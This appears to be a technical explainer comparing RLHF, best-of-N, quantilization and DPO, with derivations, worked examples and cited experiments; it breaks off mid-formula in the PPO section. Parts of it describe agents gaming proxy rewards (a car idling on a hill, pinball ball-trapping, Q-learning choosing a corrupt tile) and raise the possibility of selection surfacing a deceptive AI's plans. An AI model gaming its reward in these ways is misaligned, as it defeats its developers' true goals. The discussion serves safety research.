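# Why RLHF, best-of-N, quantilization and DPO behave differently in practice despite their theoretical similarity

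## The four methods and what they have in common

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. After pretraining on internet text, a model only continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further to give responses that people like. Hardly anyone can write a formula for a good response, but most people can say which of two responses they prefer, and these comparisons serve as the training signal. The best-known way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer sequence that also includes imitating example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

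Three other methods have the same aim. Best-of-N sampling leaves the model as it is and picks the highest scorer among several responses. Quantilization, which comes from theoretical work on AI safety, picks at random among the high scorers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons without reinforcement learning. All four shift a model's outputs towards high-scoring responses while limiting how far they move from where they started, and in theory they produce the same distribution or closely related ones. In practice they differ in how far the outputs drift, how many labels and how much computing they need, how diverse the outputs are, and how they fail.

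### Policies, preference pairs and drift

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). The model is therefore a distribution over complete responses, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The distribution is too large to list in full. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*), which allows about 10⁵¹ different responses of ten tokens. The reference model, π_ref, is the policy before preference training begins.

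A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts an apology with a new deadline, and the other advises the student to say they were busy. The apology is labeled as the better response.

Most methods turn such labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

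P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. One justification for this formula is that people perceive each reward with some random error. Zeng and colleagues show that the formula follows exactly if these errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and DPO depends on this property.

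A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. The common practice, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, is to start from a copy of the reference model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training then makes the observed labels as likely as possible, by minimising the average over all preference pairs of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

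where y_w is the preferred response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one.

The last ingredient is a measure of drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy from the reference model is the average log probability ratio between them, over responses that the new policy produces:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses y from π

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a policy drops half of the reference model's responses, by probability, and doubles the probability of the rest. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The divergence is infinite if a policy gives any probability to a response the reference model cannot produce.

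### The four procedures

RLHF begins with a model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample pairs of responses from it, collect labels, fit a reward model and freeze it. They then train a copy of the reference model to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where beta (β) sets how heavily drift counts against reward. The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts β times the log probability ratio from each score. A second network, the critic, estimates what score to expect from each point in a response, and the gap between the outcome and that expectation becomes the token's "advantage". The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO also cuts off the gain from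 any change once a token's probability has moved by more than a small fraction within the round. So two separate restraints are at work: the clipping holds the policy near its own previous version, and the KL penalty holds it near the reference model. Several algorithms do the same job without a critic. RLOO, for instance, compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

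Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It requires no further training, but every query takes N generations.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015, before any of this work on chatbots, as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a goal. She was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. *New paper* (MIRI, 2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking actions by expected utility and choosing at random from the top fraction q of some base distribution, such as the actions a human would be likely to take. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function. For a language model, the base distribution is the reference model and the utility is the reward model's score. One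 can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by drawing a hundred responses, keeping the ten with the highest scores and returning one of them at random.

DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or fresh samples. It uses ordinary gradient descent, much as in supervised training. For each pair, it needs only the log probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. Its connection to RLHF comes from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

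### The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with a flawless reward and perfect exploration, and cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which unpenalised training made text less fluent and less varied. Adding the penalty changes the optimal policy, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

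Fix one prompt. The objective is a single average over the policy's own responses:

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

average of [ −β · log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

The quantity under π(y|x) is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives the tilted distribution:

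π_tilt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Now replace π_ref · exp(r/β) in the objective with Z · π_tilt. The result is

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_tilt)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the tilted distribution is the only optimum.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β be 1. The unnormalised weights are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79, so the tilted probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The best response, C, is now the most likely, and the worst, A, is still possible. A smaller β would shift more probability to C, and a larger one would keep the probabilities closer to their reference values.

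Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. Maximising the KL-penalised objective is then a case of variational inference, the standard technique for finding the distribution in some family that is closest to a posterior one cannot compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same identity to whole trajectories of an AI agent, so the identity is not limited to single replies.

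Rafailov and colleagues give a more practical reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. The two accounts do not quite agree on the value of the tilted distribution. If the penalty guards against a faulty reward model, then a better reward model would justify a weaker penalty, and the posterior that a given β picks out has no special status. The Bayesian account is still useful because it separates choosing a target distribution (modelling) from sampling from it (inference). A method can therefore fail by aiming at the wrong distribution or by missing the one it aims at, and most disputes about the four methods become clearer once one knows which failure is at issue.

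### From the tilted distribution to the DPO loss

RLHF computes a reward and then looks for the policy that is optimal for it. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards. Taking logarithms of the tilted distribution and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_tilt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

We can therefore write any reward as a log probability ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute because it includes Z(x), a sum over every possible response, and even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

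The Bradley–Terry model, though, needs only the gap between two rewards. Write out the gap for a preference pair:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · log(π_tilt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β · log Z(x) − β · log(π_tilt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − β · log Z(x)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two copies of β · log Z(x) are equal and cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute directly. The final step is to put the policy under training, π, in place of the unknown optimum and to fit it by the same criterion as a reward model. The loss for one pair is

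−log σ( β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β · log(π/π_ref), which is DPO's implicit reward. In the three-response example, the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the implicit rewards at the optimum are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each implicit reward is lower than the true one by β · log Z = 1.03, so the differences between the responses' rewards are preserved. Those differences are all that can be learned from the preference labels.

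Each gradient step pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected one down. This push is close to full strength when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response far above the preferred one, and fades to almost nothing as that ranking reverses. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can fall even while both responses become less probable.

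Writing the reward as a log ratio does not rule any rewards out. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model differs from some policy's implicit reward only by a function of the prompt.

### One reference model, four multipliers

Ideally, each method multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by some factor. For RLHF and DPO, the factor is exp(r/β)/Z. For best-of-N and quantilization, it depends on the response's reward quantile u, the probability that a response sampled from the reference model scores no higher.

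If scores are continuous and never tie, best-of-N multiplies a response's likelihood under the reference model by N·u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The best of N draws falls below a given u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives a density of N·u^(N−1). With N = 10, a response at the very top becomes ten times as likely as under the reference model, and a median response becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

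| Method | Multiplier on the reference probability | Setting that controls it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | exp(r/β)/Z | β |
| Best-of-N | N·u^(N−1) | N |
| Quantilizer | 1/q if u is above 1 − q, otherwise 0 | q |

The best-of-N multiplier is an exponential tilt, since N·u^(N−1) equals N·exp((N−1)·log u). Setting the reward to log u and β to 1/(N−1) in the formula for the tilted distribution gives best-of-N exactly, with Z = 1/N. Best-of-2 corresponds to β = 1 and best-of-11 to β = 0.1. So best-of-N exactly solves a KL-penalised problem, but the reward in that problem is the logarithm of a rank.

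Whether best-of-N also solves RLHF's problem, which uses the reward model's raw score, depends on how the scores are distributed. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous scores, the two distributions coincide if and only if the raw reward is a stretched and shifted log u. Scores would have to be concentrated just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down, and there is no general reason to expect this of a reward model. For other distributions, the match is approximate at best. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives one such approximation under strong assumptions, in which the β for the raw score shrinks only about as fast as one over the square root of log N.

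Balasundaram and Rameshwar also proved that the per-token gap between the two distributions goes to zero as outputs become very long. They model text as a Markov chain whose reward is a sum of local terms, and their proof requires N to grow exponentially with length. At a modest drift of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response would require e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, samples. The theorem explains why the two distributions are similar, but it offers little assurance that they will be close at N = 16.

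Responses are discrete, which matters when individual responses have high probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given response from a finite set with distinct scores. It is the chance that all N draws score no higher than the response, minus the chance that all N score strictly lower. In the paper's simplest example, the model has two equally likely answers, and best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^N. This is at most twice the model's original probability however large N is, whereas the continuous formula would allow a multiplier of N. The continuous formula is a good guide for open-ended text, where every single response is very improbable, but a poor one for yes-or-no questions.

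The same exact formula, applied to the three responses from before, puts the ideal results side by side:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | RLHF and DPO, β = 1 | Best-of-2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 (× 0.36) | 0.25 (× 0.5) | 0 (× 0) |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 (× 0.97) | 0.39 (× 1.3) | 0.60 (× 2) |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 (× 2.65) | 0.36 (× 1.8) | 0.40 (× 2) |

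In every column, the multiplier never falls as the reward rises, and no response appears that the reference model could not produce. Responses with equal scores keep their relative odds. Doubling all three rewards would change the RLHF and DPO column but not the other two, because best-of-N and the quantilizer use only the order of the scores. The quantilizer also fits the Bayesian view. Korbak and colleagues discuss hard requirements, such as a ban on curse words, where the target is the reference model restricted to acceptable outputs and renormalised. A quantilizer's target has the same form, with "scores in the top q" as the requirement.

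### When RLHF and DPO coincide

RLHF and DPO share a formula for their target. For both of them to reach it, and for it to be the right target, four things have to be true:

1. People's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward.
2. The preference data are unlimited and cover every response the reference model can produce.
3. The reward model can represent the true reward, and the policy can represent the resulting tilted distribution.
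4. Training finds the exact optimum, both in the two stages of RLHF and in the single stage of DPO.

The Bradley–Terry assumption differs slightly from the others because RLHF and DPO can, in principle, agree without it. If the reward model and the policy were both lookup tables with a free entry for every response, the two methods would minimise the same loss in different notation. Given full coverage and exact optimisation, they would then agree even on preferences that violate Bradley–Terry, although the result would not be what people want. With real networks, the assumption also affects whether the methods agree, because a reward network and a policy network that cannot fit the labels perfectly will make different errors.

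Coverage matters because a response that appears in no comparison has no effect on the loss. Its score under a reward model, or its probability under a policy, depends entirely on how that network generalises from the responses that do appear, and there is no reason to expect the two networks to generalise in the same way.

None of the four conditions holds in practice. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known RLHF datasets in which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Bradley–Terry can account for random mistakes well enough, but people with different tastes do not share a single reward. Preference datasets are finite and contain only a few of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt. For DPO, those responses often come from earlier models or from other models, as Lambert notes. The proof that DPO's log ratio can express any reward covers all conceivable policies,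 but a given network may not be able to represent the tilted distribution. Nobody optimises exactly, either. Zeng and colleagues point out that neither the average reward nor the KL divergence can be computed over so many possible responses, so PPO and its relatives work from samples. DPO worked well only after developers settled on surprisingly low learning rates.

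## How the ideal results differ: average drift, probability caps and quantilization

With unlimited data and perfect training, RLHF and DPO would reach the same distribution, but best-of-N and the quantilizer would still reach different ones because they limit drift differently. KL divergence measures average drift, so a policy can make a few rare responses a thousand times more likely and still have a low KL divergence, as long as those responses remain a small share of its output. A probability-ratio cap instead limits how much more likely each response can become.

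### Three goals and their optimal policies

The tilted distribution has the highest average reward of any policy within a given limit on KL divergence, because it alone maximises average reward minus β times KL divergence.

If the KL limit is replaced with a cap, so that no response may become more than M times as likely as under the reference model, the policy that collects the most reward is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. It gives the top-scoring response M times its reference probability, does the same for the next best, and continues until the probabilities add up to one. By then it has used the top 1/M of the reference model's probability, and all other responses get zero. Any other policy within the cap puts some probability on lower-scoring responses that it could have put on higher-scoring ones.

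Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, derive the same distribution from a penalty that applies only to the probability a policy assigns beyond M times the reference level. If the penalty's weight is at least as high as the largest possible reward, the optimal policy samples from the top-scoring 1/M of the reference model's distribution. They present this policy as a variant of best-of-N, but it is a quantilizer.

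Best-of-N is very nearly optimal for a different goal, winning as many comparisons as possible under a limit on KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved this in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* for a judge who always prefers the response with the higher reward. With such a judge, a response at reward quantile u beats a random response from the reference model with probability u, so a policy's win rate is the average u of its responses. Maximising the win rate is therefore RLHF's problem with u in place of the raw reward, and the solution is a tilted distribution with multipliers proportional to exp(c·u), where a larger c allows more drift. Best-of-N is also a tilted distribution, but with log u in place of u. It comes close to the optimum because it puts most of its probability near the top of the ranking, where log u is almost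 equal to u − 1.

Averaging over the best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1), gives

win rate = N/(N+1), KL divergence = log N − (N−1)/N

For discrete responses, the true KL divergence is slightly lower. Best-of-N falls furthest short of the optimum at N = 2, where it wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%.

Gui and colleagues prefer win rate to average reward because, in their setting, comparisons show which response is better but not by how much. That is true if a judge always makes the same choice between the same two responses. Under Bradley–Terry, how often people choose one response over another also shows the size of the gap in reward, so average reward is meaningful there too. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal when a narrow win and a large one should count differently.

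### A worked example

Suppose the reference model's responses have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response's reward then equals its quantile, so a policy's mean reward is also its win rate. The reference model scores 0.5.

Best-of-4 has a mean reward of 4/5 and a KL divergence of log 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence is log(1/q), and its mean reward is 1 − q/2. For the tilted distribution, write c for 1/β. Integrating exp(c·u) between 0 and 1 gives

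mean reward = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

cap = c/(1 − e^(−c))

KL divergence = c · mean reward − log((e^c − 1)/c)

In the table, the first three policies have the same KL divergence and the last three have the same cap.

| Policy | Setting | Mean reward | KL divergence (nats) | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | β = 0.203 | 0.804 | 0.636 | 4.95 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.529 | 0.735 | 0.636 | 1.89 |
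| Best-of-4 | N = 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 4 |
| Tilted distribution | β = 0.255 | 0.765 | 0.466 | 4 |
| Quantilizer | q = 0.25 | 0.875 | 1.386 | 4 |

At equal KL divergence, the quantilizer comes last by a wide margin. It treats a response that barely passes its threshold the same as the best one, which uses average drift inefficiently. At an equal probability cap it comes first, but with more than twice the KL divergence of best-of-4. A comparison can therefore favour either the quantilizer or the tilted distribution, depending on whether the experimenter fixes the cap or the KL divergence.

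The results also depend on the shape of the reward distribution. If the rewards instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, most responses score low and a few score far higher. Best-of-4 and the quantilizer use only the ranking, so their win rates, KL divergences and caps stay the same. At 0.636 nats, the tilted distribution now has a mean reward of 2.59, against 2.08 for best-of-4 and 1.64 for the quantilizer. But its win rate drops to 72%, below 80% for best-of-4 and 74% for the quantilizer, because it shifts probability to the few very high-scoring responses at the expense of merely good ones. It also no longer has a cap, since exp(r/β) grows without limit as the reward rises. A real model has a highest-scoring response, so some cap exists, but it depends on the most extreme score that the reward model would ever give. This makes the cap unreliable if large errors are common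 among the extreme scores.

KL divergence is also an unreliable measure of side effects. Gui and colleagues found large changes in response length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents without long-horizon reward hacking, lists a similar weakness in its table of safety methods: all methods that keep a policy near a safe starting point use a measure of distance that has no connection to risk. A cap on probabilities is also a measure of distance, but it comes with a guarantee about harm.

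### What a cap guarantees

Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference model's responses is harmful, and the reward model mistakenly gives all of these the same high score and all other responses the same low score. A tilted distribution with a KL divergence of 0.636 nats can produce harmful responses 10.6% of the time, a thousandfold increase. Best-of-4 drifts no further on average, but it can return a harmful response only if at least one of its four draws is harmful, which has a probability of at most 4 in 10,000.

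Taylor's guarantee, that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference model's, rests on the same reasoning. Let c(y) be a cost that the reward model does not detect, and assume it is never negative. Write π_q for the quantilizer. Since no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely,

Σ π_q(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) · c(y) = (1/q) · Σ π_ref(y) · c(y)

The proof assumes nothing about the reward model, so the bound holds however misleading the scores are. The same bound holds for best-of-N with N in place of 1/q, because best-of-N can return a response y only if y is among the N draws, which has probability at most N · π_ref(y). For the tilted distribution, the factor is exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest score of any response, which developers have no easy way to find.

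Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in this respect. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the theorem in terms of guaranteed performance. Suppose developers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that it averages at most k under the reference model. If a policy multiplies the probability of one response by M, and of no response by more than M, its expected cost is M·k in the worst case, when the entire hidden cost lies on that response. Its guaranteed performance is therefore at most its average reward minus M·k. For any given M, the quantilizer has the highest average reward and therefore the best guarantee. A policy that can produce a response the reference model never would has no guarantee, because the cost of that response could be arbitrarily high.

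The example with evenly spread rewards shows how much this helps. With k = 0.02, a quantilizer guarantees a net reward of 1 − q/2 − 0.02/q, which peaks at 0.80 when q = 0.2. Best-of-N guarantees at most 0.74, at N = 6, the best tilted distribution guarantees about 0.72, and copying the reference model guarantees 0.48. The best q rises with k until, at k = 0.5, imitating the reference model is the best choice. These figures are for the worst case. If the hidden cost is the same for every response, every policy loses k, and a quantilizer's caution has no benefit.

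Errors in the reward model multiply in the same way. Sriraman and Block measure them by the rate ε at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about two typical reference responses. When one of the two responses comes from a policy with cap M instead, the rate is at most M·ε. Extra samples in best-of-N therefore make better responses available but also weaken the guarantee. Their bound on how far best-of-N's win rate can fall below a better policy's has one part that is roughly N·ε and another that covers good responses N samples are unlikely to include. They prove that when N is well tuned, no other way of choosing among samples has a better worst case than best-of-N, up to a logarithmic factor.

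A quantilizer sets the cap separately from the number of samples. Sriraman and Block's version draws N responses and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up, so the cap never exceeds M, however large N is. With M = 4 and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean reward is 0.80 from 4 samples (the same as best-of-4), 0.853 from 16 and 0.871 from 100, approaching a limit of 0.875.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had earlier judged best-of-N by average true reward and found it optimal only under strict assumptions about coverage. They proposed a more elaborate rejection-sampling method whose performance does not degrade as N grows. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier proof relies on a small set of responses that are improbable under the reference model but have a large effect on average reward, and that such a set barely changes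 the win rate. So the disagreement is mostly about whether to aim for average reward or win rate. Win rate is a sensible choice for everyday helpfulness but a poor one for rare disasters, because it counts a catastrophic response as one lost comparison.

### Where the guarantee fails

A factor of 1/q is only reassuring if the reference model is safe. If it causes harm one time in a hundred, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may do so one time in ten. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also describes q as dangerous to adjust, because lowering it appears to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.

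Language models are a natural choice for the trusted distribution because they learn from what people write. Jermyn considers using them this way in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on an AI safety forum. One could prompt a model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish some task, but it might write as someone who believes they are good but isn't. Stronger selection also favours less typical authors. Among the plans that a brilliant biologist might write, the highest-scoring could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant biologist. A cap still limits how much selection can increase the probability of such a plan, but nobody knows how probable the plan was before selection.

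The guarantee also depends on the sign of the hidden term. Taylor assumed that responses can be worse than their scores suggest but never better. Carey showed that if they can be better by up to some amount b, the largest possible loss grows from k/q to k/q + (1/q − 1)·b, because hidden benefits in some responses can offset hidden harms in others in the reference model's average. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1, so that the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 may keep exactly the harmful half, so that every response it gives has a hidden harm of 1.

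Carey showed that if hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If costs are bounded but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or outright maximisation, and a quantilizer is worse than both. Taylor's assumption allows a single response to be arbitrarily costly, but the bound is useful only if the reference model's average cost is finite and small. Jermyn doubts that useful bounds of this kind exist.

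Repeated choices cause a different problem, because the multipliers compound. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picked each token separately from the top half of the next-token distribution. After 100 tokens, the whole response could be 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the reference model, which is too loose a cap to be useful. A chatbot can avoid this by quantilizing complete responses. The problem returns for an agent that acts over many steps, because a plan can be harmful as a whole while each step looks ordinary. If each choice does harm independently of the others, the harms add up, and the expected total is at most 1/q times that of the reference model. This bound doesn't hold for harm that comes from combinations of choices, and MIRI notes that Taylor's paper showed ordinary quantilizers doing badly in repeated games.

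### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in three modified control and video-game environments. In each, the agent received a proxy reward that differed from the true one:

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | 3,835 |
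| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

The demonstrations came from people playing the games. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared the quantilizer with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise the proxy.

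The maximisers exploited the proxy in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and ignored the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximiser in every environment. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q were about the same as the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore true only for the maximiser.

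Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, where the hidden term was a pure penalty, but quantilization worked best in Hopper. This is probably due in part to a shortage of data. The top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations is 38 games, but the top 1% of 380 is about four, which gives a network very little to learn from. A quantilizer that samples from a language model avoids this problem because it can generate as many responses as it needs and doesn't have to train on the selected ones.

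In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. Their version of a quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, then picks a random state whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays in it. They proved that this agent loses no more than about 6% of the maximum reward if good states are plentiful, the agent can stay in any state it likes, and at most 0.1% of states are corrupt. Under the same conditions, a conventional agent can lose nearly all of the maximum reward, because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward.

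Their experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One, two or four goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The other agents were Q-learning, a standard algorithm that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and a softmax version that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their estimated value. Everitt and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The ideal value in the table assumes that the agent is equally likely to choose each goal tile and the corrupt tile.

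| Goal tiles | Ideal quantilizer | Quantilizer (thresholds 0.2, 0.5, 0.8) | Softmax | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38, 0.13, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile, where it observed a reward of about 0.92 but its true reward was almost zero. The quantilizer came close to its ideal value with two or four goals, though its results varied greatly between runs. With one goal, it fell well short at the higher thresholds. The quantilizer evidently did not follow its rule perfectly, since all three thresholds admit the same tiles and an agent that did would have scored the same with each.

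The softmax agent's poor result is only weak evidence against RLHF's target, even though the agent has the same exponential form as the tilted distribution. An example from Everitt and colleagues shows why. Many actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, so a softmax over actions nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizer over states chooses evenly between the two. A quantilizer over actions would fail just as badly as the softmax, so the advantage comes from the base distribution, which gives each state equal weight however many actions lead to it. For language models, the methods compared here all start from the same reference model, so none of them has that advantage over the others.

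### Cost, and the lack of evidence from language models

Jermyn's main objection to quantilizers is the amount of computation they need. Finding an output in the top fraction q takes about 1/q samples but gives only log₂(1/q) bits of selection, so a thousand samples give about ten bits. Jermyn suspects that developers would gain more by using the computation to train a larger model for longer. In Jermyn's view, safety doesn't justify the extra computation either, because quantilizing a model increases its danger as much as its capability.

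One commenter replied to the post that quantilizers are meant to be safer than a system trained to maximise, not safer than the underlying model, and only in cases where that model is safe and mild selection is enough. The commenter conceded that the extra computation matters, but suggested training a second model on the selected outputs so that users would not have to repeat the sampling every time. Another commenter proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its idea of an ordinary answer improves over time. The caps would compound here as well, so three rounds of selecting the top tenth and retraining on it could make an output up to a thousand times as likely as it was under the original model. Jermyn was still concerned, because a gradual path from an average human to a dangerous system seemed entirely possible.

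The extra computation is easier to justify for a chatbot than for the superhuman scientists Jermyn had in mind. Best-of-N needs the same amount at run time and is widely used. Scepticism about this approach has persisted for advanced agents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting how hard a system optimises would restrict all its planning, and does not expect this to be a cost-effective safety measure.

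No published test appears to compare a quantilizer with RLHF, DPO or best-of-N on a language model. The direct evidence, all from before 2020, comes from Carey's three environments and a 25-tile grid. Plain imitation did better than quantilization in two of Carey's environments. A test on a language model would be simple, since a best-of-N system already draws and scores the samples that a quantilizer needs. The closest practical evidence comes from best-of-N, which is identical to Sriraman and Block's sampling procedure when N is at most M. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method except where people want to add samples without making the result worse.

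## Sampling a target exactly and training a network to reach it

Best-of-N samples exactly from its ideal distribution, one prompt at a time. RLHF has no equally simple way to sample from the tilted distribution, so developers train a network towards it. One set of weights has to approximate a different target for every prompt, and each training step uses a gradient estimated from a few samples. The trained network can therefore differ from the tilted distribution even when that distribution is the right target.

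### One policy-gradient update

For a single prompt, write R(y) for a response's score minus its KL penalty, r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). RLHF maximises the average of R(y) over the policy's own responses. Sampling a token is not a differentiable step, so the training code can't simply trace the score back to the weights. Policy-gradient methods get around this with the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, which turns the gradient into an average that samples can estimate:

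gradient = average of [ R(y) · ∇log π(y|x) ] over responses y from π

R(y) also depends on the weights through the KL penalty, but the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero. PPO estimates the gradient from a batch of sampled and scored responses. It replaces R(y) with the advantage A, which is R(y) minus a baseline, the expected score. PPO takes several steps on each batch before sampling again, and clips the gain from large changes to the policy.

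A small example shows why the baseline matters. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a prompt, with rewards 11 and 10, and produces the better one with probability σ(z), where z is its only parameter. At z = 0, the responses are equally likely and the true gradient of the average reward with respect to z is 0.25. Without a baseline, sampling the better response gives an estimate of 5.5, and sampling the worse one gives −5. These estimates average to 0.25, but each is at least twenty times that size, and the second has the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards makes both estimates exactly 0.25.

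With real text, a baseline removes only part of the noise. A response of several hundred tokens gets one score. If that score is good, the update makes the irrelevant tokens more likely along with the useful ones, and only averaging over many samples separates the two.

For the clipping, let ρ be the policy's current probability of a response divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. PPO maximises the average of

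min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

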